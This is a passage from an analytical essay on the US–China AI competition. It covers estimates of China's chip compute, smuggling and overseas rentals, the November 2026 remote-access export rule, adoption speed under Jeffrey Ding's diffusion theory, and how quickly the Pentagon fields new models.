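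Heim's forecast about models was too early, since the best Chinese models were still three to eight months behind at the end of 2026. His point about compute has held up better. In 2022 the United States was adding 45–50% of the world's new AI compute, measured by power draw, and China 30–35%. Dylan Patel estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that by August 2026 the shares were 70% and under 10%. The ten-to-one figure is less certain, because Heim's own chart showed the United States with 77% of the total and China with 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to one.

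### Counting China's chips

China's compute is hard to count because many of its chips arrived illegally or are in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to add up the compute from every source. It counted in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
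| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Sold by Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips come mostly from sales data. The figures for smuggling and renting come from simulations that combine many guesses, and one news report can change them a lot. When ChinaTalk learned about an alleged $2.6 billion smuggling scheme, its estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

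China had about 14% of the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI put at 20 million H100-equivalents. Even if American companies could use all the rest, they would have only about six times as much as China.

The next day ChinaTalk published a second estimate under the same title, working backward from what people in China use AI for. It found that AI services keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy at any moment. Serving chips are busy about 55% of the time, because providers need spare capacity for peak hours, and training needs another 128,000. Finally, it assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in regular use, while the rest are in transit, being installed or in reserve:

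$$\frac{237{,}000 / 0.55 + 128{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

The match with the first estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% figure is a guess. The result would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%. If 20% is right, most of China's chips are barely used, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese developers' complaints of a shortage. Either China has fewer chips than estimated, or many of them belong to the wrong companies or don't work well enough.

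Other estimates of smuggling are higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's total. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At 2 kilowatts each, that would be 750,000 chips, and each of the newest is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

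SemiAnalysis takes some of its evidence from public trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Ordinary servers also take indirect routes, but those passing through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000–450,000 each, a typical price for an AI server.

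Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. It estimates that the ratio will be six or seven to one in 2027 if the American government doesn't tighten its controls, which is close to the other national estimates. China has four times as many people, so the ratio per person is around 25 to 1, though American chips also serve users in many other countries.

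China may have somewhat more serving capacity than the totals suggest. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, which is the bottleneck when a model writes its answer. ChinaTalk counted China's 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but noted that an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving. If each H20 counts as one H100, China's total rises to 4.1 million H100-equivalents. That overstates China's capacity to serve coding agents, because reading their long prompts takes a lot of arithmetic.

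### What a lab can do with 150 megawatts

The capacity gap between individual developers is much wider than the gap between the countries. Dylan Patel estimates that most leading Chinese labs each have 100–200 megawatts in total, with ByteDance well above that. He expects Anthropic to have more than 5,000 megawatts by the end of 2026, though Moonshot's models are only months behind Anthropic's.

A single training run can't easily use thousands of megawatts. Anthropic's main run for Mythos, for example, used less than 200 megawatts. Chips have to keep exchanging results during training, which is difficult when they are spread over several sites. In the later stage, when the model practices on problems, generating more attempts doesn't always make it better. A lab with 200 megawatts can therefore match the biggest run that a much larger lab would attempt.

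Chinese training runs have also been smaller. Epoch AI estimated that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If an H100 does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 2,800 of them could complete that training in 60 days, drawing less than 6 megawatts.

The United States and China differ in everything else. The table applies Patel's split of a leading lab's compute to both countries, though Chinese labs may divide theirs differently.

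| | Anthropic | Typical leading Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 MW | 150 MW |
| Research | 2,500 MW | 75 MW |
| Development | 500 MW | 15 MW |
| Serving | 2,000 MW | 60 MW |

A two-month run at 200 megawatts would take less than 1% of Anthropic's compute for the year. The Chinese lab would need to borrow some chips, and the run would take 22% of its compute for the year. Most of that 22% would have to be diverted from experiments or from serving customers.

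In serving, Anthropic has

$$\frac{5{,}000}{150} \approx 33$$

times as much compute. If the Chinese model needs only a fifth as much per task, Anthropic can still complete about seven times as many tasks. It therefore delivers more value unless its average task is worth less than 15% as much as the Chinese lab's. Lab A, by contrast, needed tasks worth four times as much as its rival's.

The assumption that the Chinese model needs a fifth as much compute per task as Anthropic's is probably generous to the Chinese lab. Kimi K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5, and Anthropic's price very likely included more profit, so the difference in compute was smaller than the difference in price. If the Chinese model needs a third as much compute, Anthropic can complete 11 times as many tasks as the Chinese lab.

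### Letting others serve the model

But Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight, so cloud companies in China and abroad can also run them on their own chips. Dylan Patel's figure for Anthropic includes the chips that Amazon uses to run Claude for its own customers. For a fair comparison, Moonshot's total should include the chips that other companies use to serve Kimi.

With that included, the gap could nearly disappear. If Kimi needs a fifth of the compute per task, 400 megawatts running Kimi could complete as many tasks as Anthropic's 2,000 megawatts. Those 400 megawatts are less than 1% of the roughly 49 gigawatts that the world should have at the end of 2026. So a shortage of chips at Moonshot doesn't have to limit how many people use Kimi. Usage depends more on how many customers want it and whether other companies can make money serving it.

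Moonshot gains much less when another company serves Kimi than Anthropic gains from its own models, because most of the revenue goes to the other company and Moonshot can't use it to rent more chips. Anthropic has been able to pay SpaceX's high prices because it collects the revenue from its own models.

China's serving capacity doesn't grow either. A Chinese cloud company that serves Kimi uses chips from the same 2.8 million. An American start-up that runs Kimi on American chips uses American serving capacity, even though the model is Chinese. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, also for SemiAnalysis, that many American start-ups rely on Chinese models.

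Open weights also help preserve the American lead in serving, because American companies can run Kimi too. With six times as much compute as China, they could complete about six times as many of the same tasks. If they used all their chips for models that need five times as much compute per task, they would complete only 1.2 times as many tasks as China. But they need those models only for tasks where the extra ability justifies the extra compute.

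Heim expected the compute gap to limit China's influence abroad, because China would have little capacity left to serve foreign customers. Releasing open weights partly avoids this limit, because a developer can then reach users in Brazil or Indonesia without supplying the chips, provided someone there has suitable ones.

### Signs of a shortage in China

Jing Yang, The Information's Asia bureau chief, says in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026) that DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on. Many American cloud companies, by contrast, have customers waiting but no way to finance the chips. Smith (2026) reports in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that some leading Chinese developers have also said publicly that a lack of compute is holding back their models.

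The indirect ways Chinese AI companies get chips also suggest that they can't buy all they need from Nvidia. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, described Chinese financing filings in which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others.

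A shortage at an open-weight developer can be harder to see than Anthropic's was. If Moonshot raised its prices much or customers hit a usage cap, they could buy the same model from another host. A cap at Moonshot therefore turns away less work than a cap at Anthropic. The same applies to DeepSeek, Z.ai, and Alibaba's openly released models.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese businesses building AI into their own software need 50,000 H100-equivalents, the largest single item in serving but only about 40% of what American businesses use. The 300 million people in China who occasionally ask a short question need only about 1,000 in total. Recommendation systems, surveillance, military uses and industrial systems take another 75,000 or so, though the author has little confidence in that number.

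ChinaTalk concluded that China may have plenty of compute for serving and still lack the advanced chips to train its next models quickly. Heim had argued nearly the reverse. Both could be right at different levels of demand. If use of AI in China grows fivefold in a year, as ChinaTalk says token use has been growing worldwide, serving and training at the current efficiency will need

$$5 \times 431{,}000 + 128{,}000 \approx 2.3 \text{ million}$$

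H100-equivalents. That is 80% of all the chips China had, including those in transit and in reserve. Tenfold growth would require 4.4 million. China might therefore have enough chips for its present use but run short within about a year, unless it gets many more or its models need much less compute to run.

### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three-quarters of the computing power that Chinese chip companies have sold. ChinaTalk counted 600,000 of the older 910B and 650,000 of the 910C, and rated each 910C at 77% of an H100. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). That figure would lower China's total by about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

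Huawei's sales are also weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make. Huawei got about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, from TSMC in Taiwan through a Chinese proxy company. An Ascend 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so all the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count would need 1.9 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC.

Memory may be a bigger problem for China than processors. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's production the following year, but Heim thought Chinese companies had stockpiled enough for several years. A memory shortage would hurt serving especially, because serving depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

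Chinese labs need their best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training, which leaves more of the serving to Huawei chips and older Nvidia chips. Serving is also easier than training on weaker hardware, because a small group of chips can handle user requests independently, while a training run may link tens of thousands of chips.

### The export rules in December 2026

Nvidia could sell the H20 chip to China until April 2025. In December 2025 the US government began allowing sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, but buyers need a license. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have arrived in China, making up under 2% of the country's compute.

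Renting had been the larger source, and it was generally legal as long as the chips' owner wasn't Chinese. Kimi K3's success drew attention to it. In August 2026, a US agency was studying how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cited a forecast, reported by the South China Morning Post, that China's rented compute would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

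On November 19, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or owned by Chinese parent companies. They also need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that qualifies for an exemption.

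Compute is "significant" when it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips does 720,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{720{,}000 \times 4} \approx 4 \text{ racks}$$

Four racks running Kimi K2.6 can serve about 50,000 people at once if their prompts are short, or roughly 1,200 agents with very long ones.

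A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting a few racks in each of many data centers. This would be useless for a large training run but could work for serving. The rule makes this difficult on a large scale because it counts data centers together if they share work as one system. Four racks draw about 0.6 megawatts, so renting 100 megawatts this way would take more than 160 separate data centers.

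Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Nanos and colleagues reported that Nvidia had already told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks had paused related loans, and that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or canceled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

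If China lost all its rented chips and nothing replaced them, its compute would fall by more than a third, and a sixfold American advantage would become more than ninefold. The actual loss will probably be smaller because BIS may grant licenses. Nanos and colleagues also pointed out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs may do more training in China and more serving overseas. Open weights would help with overseas serving, because the rule covers compute that data centers provide to Chinese companies. An American or Malaysian company that downloads Kimi and sells the output to its own customers doesn't seem to fall under it.

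Patel, Doug and colleagues opposed this kind of restriction a week before it came into force. They argued that when Chinese labs rent chips abroad, American companies profit and the US government can monitor what the labs do. The government can also cut off their access almost immediately, which it can't do with chips inside China. This is a reasonable argument for letting the labs rent some compute, but it assumes that the government would notice a problem in time. China also has more capacity for serving and research while the arrangement lasts.

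### Jensen Huang's case

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that China already has enough compute. Huang said Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity that is easy to find in China. AI work can run on many chips in parallel, so a company with slower chips can use four or ten times as many. Older chips need more power for the same work, but China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

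Huang would profit from selling more chips to China, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Smith asked why anyone would pay so much for Nvidia's chips if many cheap old ones did just as well. Smith also noted that Huang called Chinese researchers "limited in compute" in the same interview. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* objected to the idea that more compute stops mattering beyond a fixed amount. It agreed with Patel that a million AI hackers would be far more dangerous than a thousand.

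The evidence on training mostly supports Huang, since a single large run takes less than 200 megawatts. A fixed threshold also makes some sense for one-off results, such as finding a flaw in an important program, but much less sense for everyday work.

China can't close the serving gap just by using more old chips, because it doesn't have nearly enough of them. Heim estimated that it would take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The United States is adding around 21 gigawatts in 2026, enough for about 10 million recent chips at 2 kilowatts each. At Heim's ratio, China would need more than 30 million Ascends to match that one year's addition. Plentiful electricity would let China run that many, but ChinaTalk counted only 1.25 million in total.

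### Subsidies and forecasts

Chinese investors have been less willing than American ones to invest huge sums in AI start-ups, which Dylan Patel thinks explains part of the compute gap. Once China's financial system backs an industry, though, it does so heavily. By Patel's account, Chinese chipmakers get more subsidies than those in the rest of the world combined. Most of this money pays for factories that will take years to have an effect, so it can't give DeepSeek or Moonshot more serving capacity during the few months in which an American model is ahead.

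Patel expects new Chinese factories to start making a difference in 2027 and especially in 2028, when they could produce 5–10 gigawatts of AI chips. That would bring China to 30 gigawatts at most, or about 18% of the 169 gigawatts that his growth figures imply for the world. He thinks it reasonable that China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, including some foreign chips. If most of those chips were Chinese, the 50 gigawatts would do only as much work as 20 gigawatts of American chips.

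Dwarkesh Patel took this to mean that the leading American lab might have more compute in 2028 than all of China in 2029 or even 2030. Dylan Patel agreed, as long as nothing slows the American labs down. Under his most aggressive assumptions about how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic can buy, each would have about 43 gigawatts by the end of 2028. China's 80 gigawatts a year later would be equivalent to about 32 if all the chips were Chinese.

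Chinese production also depends on foreign chipmaking machines. According to ChinaTalk, these machines matter more than chip sales, because without them Chinese factories couldn't make even what they make today. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would extend controls on these machines from particular companies to all of China, restrict repairs to machines already there, and press allied countries to do the same.

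Rhodium Group compared two possible American policies. In one, the government lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces the new rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows how many times as much compute the United States would have as China under each policy.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
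|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American clouds | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In each column, the gap is wider under strict controls. But Huang and others argue that controls push China to build up its own industry faster. If they are right, rentals would come with slow Chinese growth and strict controls with fast growth, and the United States would have five times as much compute as China in 2030 either way. Strict controls would then widen the gap only before 2030, starting in 2027, when it would be 12 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

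## Comparing how fast the United States and China put AI to use

The United States has several times as many AI chips as China, but chips only set an upper limit on how much work AI can do. A factory gets nothing from a model until its managers have approved it, connected it to the factory's records and changed how people work. If Chinese organizations do this faster than American ones, China could get more out of weaker models.

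### When slow adoption cancels a lead

In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described what slows large companies in adopting AI. Someone has to change the security permissions and rewrite the old programs that check code before release. An executive who approves $50 million for Claude Code then has to justify it to managers two levels down, who have to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it. Amodei said that big companies were still adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology. But he thought it might take a year or two, or conceivably five, for AI to bring in trillions of dollars, even once it can match top human experts.

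Delays like these shrink a country's lead only if they are longer there than in the rival country. Let L be the American lead time in months, and let a<sub>US</sub> and a<sub>CN</sub> be the usual delay in each country between a model's release and its routine use. Chinese organizations are then working with more capable models than American ones if

$$a_{CN} + L < a_{US}$$

Suppose American labs lead by six months, American companies take 12 months to put a new model into routine use, and Chinese companies take four. The Chinese companies are then using models as good as those American labs released 10 months ago, while the American companies are using models released 12 months ago. If both take 12 months, the American companies keep the full six-month lead.

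The lead is only three to eight months, so a moderate difference in adoption speed could cancel it. But the formula covers only the quality of the models in use. A country also gains if more of its organizations use AI or if they use it for more of their work.

### Two national strategies

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that the best models will bring a lasting advantage, and China as betting on wide use of cheaper models at home and abroad. It argues that a model 90% as capable as the best one, but far cheaper to run, will win most ordinary uses, and that each new user then provides data and feedback that help improve it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives a similar account but treats China's choice as partly forced, because export controls limit its computing power.

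China's main plan for AI adoption is AI Plus. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices are more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

The State Council does not say what the 70% is a share of. Its category of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables, so a person who buys a new phone with an AI assistant might count toward the target without using the assistant for work. Phone makers could bring China close to 70% even if its hospitals and factories changed very little. Rhodium Group also calls the targets vague and hard to quantify, and reads them as a sign of ambition.

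The plan's practical measures matter more. They include national sites for testing AI applications, rules that tolerate failed trials, government purchasing, and training in AI skills. A later manufacturing policy is more concrete. According to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the government will select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Another CSET excerpt shows that it also wants factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models, alongside specialized models for every industry.

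Some of this adoption would need little of China's scarce data-center compute, because a small model can run on a chip inside a car or a robot. Rhodium Group thinks China is well placed for this kind of adoption. China's electronics makers are close together and can redesign a robot and scale up production quickly. China also controls much of the supply of the magnets and batteries that American robot makers need.

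The American counterpart is the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* describes measures to speed up permits for data centers, open federal land to them and train the electricians they need. The plan also promotes adoption through measures such as sites where companies can test AI tools, but it sets no national target like China's.

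The documents only loosely fit the idea of two bets. The State Council also wants better AI chips, very large computing clusters and new model designs, and the founder of the Chinese lab Zhipu told employees in July that the company was still pursuing artificial general intelligence. In the United States, the Pentagon has pushed adoption harder than almost anything in AI Plus (see the section on armed forces below). The two countries differ mostly in emphasis, and China's emphasis is probably due in large part to its shortage of chips.

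### Adoption figures for 2026

Few comparable figures exist for the two countries. One of the most useful is ChinaTalk's estimate, from the previous section, that Chinese businesses use about 40% as much compute as American ones to run AI in their own software. China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, so Chinese businesses use about 60% as much of this compute per dollar of output.

But cheaper models use less compute for the same task. If Chinese businesses need only a third as much per task, they complete

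$$0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$$

times as many tasks as American businesses, with less than half the compute. The estimate is therefore compatible with either country being ahead in the number of tasks. It says nothing about how much those tasks are worth.

Download counts have a similar problem. JPMorganChase cites estimates that worldwide downloads of Chinese models caught up with those of American models in 2025. But a company can download a model once and then use it heavily or not at all. The counts also leave out closed models such as Claude, which customers can't download and which make up most of what the leading American labs sell.

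According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier models. Anthropic competes with those open-weight models, but its revenue supports the claim. Rhodium Group reports that American companies are moving more of their routine work to cheap open-weight models and keeping expensive models for complex work. Both accounts can be right if the use of open-weight models is growing from a small base.

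JPMorganChase cites estimates from 2025 that as many as 80% of Chinese data centers may be idle. The bank's analysts blame a lack of advanced AI servers to put in them, so the idle centers are another misleading sign of low demand.

American businesses probably still use AI more than Chinese ones do, but the evidence is weak. It is also unclear how much either country gains from using it. JPMorganChase noted in May 2026 that the productivity gains investors were counting on had not yet appeared in figures for the whole American economy.

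### Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made the best-known argument that adoption decides which country benefits from a new technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in almost every industry. Ding said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that technologies have an effect only when they reach the people who could use them. The country that gains most is therefore the one that spreads such a technology most widely, which may not be the country that invented it or dominates the industry that makes it.

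*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, covers the historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many mechanics and engineers, some taught at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes, who could put machines into all kinds of workshops. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the best chemists and a dominant chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across many industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers then spread faster through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s while Japan fell behind.

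Ding's explanation is that spreading a technology takes many people with ordinary engineering skills, not just a few brilliant inventors, and that countries differ in how well they train these people. Ding also tested this on computerization in a wider group of countries.

Ding concluded that the United States was in a better position than China to spread AI. The United States has more computer skills throughout its economy, and its companies have been quicker to adopt earlier kinds of software. Figures from Americans for Responsible Innovation fit this conclusion. China had 7 million software engineers in 2023 and the United States had 4 million, which comes to about 5 per thousand people in China and 12 in the United States. JPMorganChase nevertheless cites Ding to support the view that China's focus on wide use may pay off.

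David Kang, one of the reviewers, offered a simpler explanation for Japan. It had far fewer people than the United States, so its economy could never have grown as large. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it can match the American economy with only a quarter of the output per person. Ding replied that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer than Kang suggested. Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China's today. That answers the claim that Japan was too small to be a serious rival, but Kang is right that China has more room to grow.

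Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen objected that Ding identifies good training systems partly by looking at which countries succeeded. Ding conceded that the form of these systems has changed from one revolution to the next and that the book does not specify which arrangements work best. This makes it hard to use the theory to predict whether AI Plus will succeed, because a government that copies an earlier system, such as mechanics' institutes, can't be sure it will suit AI.

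Timing is the most serious problem in applying the theory to AI leads. Daniel Drezner pointed out that a general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity. If AI takes that long, neither a six-month lead in models nor a somewhat faster start on adoption would matter much. Both would matter much more if AI spreads in a few years, as Amodei expects.

Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might be a special case because it can replace workers and drive its own spread. An electric motor couldn't rewire a factory, but an AI agent may be able to connect itself to a company's records and rewrite the old software that gets in its way. A country could then make up for a shortage of engineers by running more agents, so its serving capacity would partly determine how fast it adopts AI. That would help the United States, which has more chips, but running more agents would not remove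 legal reviews or persuade managers to change how they work.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic puts much more weight on having the best models. Its essay divides the competition into model ability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic changes that AI brings. It ranks ability first but adds that ability alone "is not sufficient".

In the first scenario, the United States tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second scenario, the United States does neither, and Chinese models stay a few months behind. China still gains the advantage, because AI Plus has spread Chinese models faster through the country's economy and armed forces.

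The second scenario largely accepts Ding's point that faster adoption decides the outcome when the lead is only a few months. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, American organizations could take a year longer than Chinese ones to adopt each model and still be using models that are as good or better. Much of the disagreement is about how long the lead can become, and whether chip controls can extend it to 12 months or more. Ding thinks American officials worry too much about inventions leaking to China and too little about training people to use them.

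Anthropic also argues that a lead is valuable before most people have adopted the model. If a Chinese lab had built something like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that the best models will speed up research on chips, biotechnology and new materials. Most of these uses need few copies of a model, so they depend much less on how quickly thousands of companies change their habits.

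The essay's policies would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and help Anthropic sell its models abroad. The argument about hacking is still good, and the Mythos results support it. The forecast that better controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months is much more speculative, since the lead at the end of 2026 was three to eight months under already strict controls.

### How fast armed forces field new models

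In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, set a public target of having the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. It said it could not rely on models that were "months or years old", and it plans to make meeting this target a main criterion in choosing suppliers. A board that meets monthly can waive any obstacle that isn't required by law. The department also accepts that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended.

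The Pentagon's experience with ChatGPT shows how far the department was from that target. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models, with Google's Gemini. Officials said ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would follow soon. In June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be available on the site in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, almost nine months after the first announcement (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Tucker (2026) mentions "months of security testing" in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

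The nine-month delay is longer than the American lead over China. It probably overstates the usual delay, because approving a new supplier takes longer than updating a model from an existing supplier. Pentagon staff also had Gemini in the meantime.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to put it to any lawful use. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. A district judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The best American model may therefore be unavailable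 to much of the American military, however far the United States leads China in AI capability.

Use of the available models has still grown very quickly. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported in September that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff had used GenAI.mil, and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. Before the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people there used generative AI. (The headline of Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure, which does not fit with 1.7 million in total.)

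These figures show how widely the tools are used, but little about what the military gained from them. Most of the work on GenAI.mil is administrative, such as planning, logistics and travel forms. The January memo ordered officials to measure the effect on military missions as well as usage. Data on that effect would be more useful, but the figures officials have announced are user counts.

There is little reliable information about how the Chinese military uses AI. Anthropic's essay says the military buys commercial AI systems and uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. The essay also claims that a government can field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", but gives no example of China doing so.

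If the Chinese military did take one month to put a new model to use, the Pentagon took nine, and the American lead was six months, China's military would be using models two months ahead of the Pentagon's. If both took one month, the Pentagon would keep the six-month lead. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that meeting the 30-day target might help the Pentagon more than several extra months of lead in the models. A small hacking unit may need only a few people and one approved computer system, so "weeks" is a more plausible timeline for it than for three million employees.

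### Serving models on classified networks

GenAI.mil's models are approved only for unclassified work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on classified networks, according to the White House. In September, at the conference Harper covered, a senior official said the Pentagon was "going to" bring leading models to its secret and top-secret networks and its most restricted programs.

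These networks need their own serving capacity, because a model that handles secret documents can't run on just any available commercial chips. Some capacity must already exist, but officials have not published how much. In June President Trump ordered the construction of high-security computing facilities to run future AI systems "at scale", which suggests existing facilities are too small for the government's plans.

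The amount of compute needed depends mainly on whether staff use chatbots or agents. Suppose a tenth of the 500,000 heavy users, or 50,000 people, are active at once. With a model the size of Kimi K2.6, one recent Nvidia rack can serve about 12,000 people with short prompts, so five racks would be enough. If each active user ran one agent with very long prompts, they would need about 170 racks, drawing roughly 25 megawatts. A larger model might need 100 megawatts. That is small by a commercial lab's standards, but the hardware would take up a lot of secure space, and each separate network needs enough compute for its own busiest hour.

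The Pentagon is already worried about compute. Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, said in September, "We don't have the capacity," and added that the whole industry had the same problem. He wants staff to use smaller models where those are good enough, just as labs move customers to cheaper models. Even a rich government with the world's best models may therefore use weaker ones for most of its work.

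### Rival labs and rival countries

A country, like a lab, can have the best models and still get less work done with them than its rival. The analogy between countries and labs fails in several other ways.

| | Rival labs | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more chips quickly | A lab can rent them, even from a rival | Export rules limit which chips China can buy and, since November 2026, how much its companies can rent abroad |
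| Losing users | Many customers can switch within a day | China blocks American models, and governments favor their own suppliers |
| Speeding up adoption | Better products, lower prices and more help for customers | Also orders, government purchasing and subsidies |
| Using the rival's models | A lab can't serve a rival's closed model | American companies can serve Chinese open-weight models |
| Keeping the lead | A lab loses it when any other lab passes it | A country keeps it if another of its own labs takes over |

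Slow adoption hurts a leading lab more than a leading country. Suppose an American bank spends eight months preparing its systems for AI agents because of what Lab A's model can do. By then Lab B's model is just as good, and the bank can use it in the same systems. A Chinese bank would still have to prepare its own systems. If both countries are equally slow, the United States keeps its lead in putting AI to use even though Lab A loses its lead over Lab B.

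Governments can also order people to adopt AI, but some changes are harder to order than others. The Pentagon could give millions of people access to Gemini within months, but it could not get ChatGPT through security testing in 30 days. Chinese officials with a 70% target may be tempted to count phones and other devices, because changing how a hospital works is much harder. A lab's revenue is a better measure of valuable work than either government's figures, because customers pay only for what they find useful.

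Open-weight models weaken one of the main arguments for China's strategy. If cheap models speed up adoption, American companies can use the same ones, while Chinese companies can't download Claude or GPT-6 Astra. To adopt AI faster than the United States, China therefore needs another advantage, such as its factories, its experience with connected devices or a government that can push many industries at once. These could be large advantages in manufacturing, but they matter less in law, finance and software, which make up much of the American economy.

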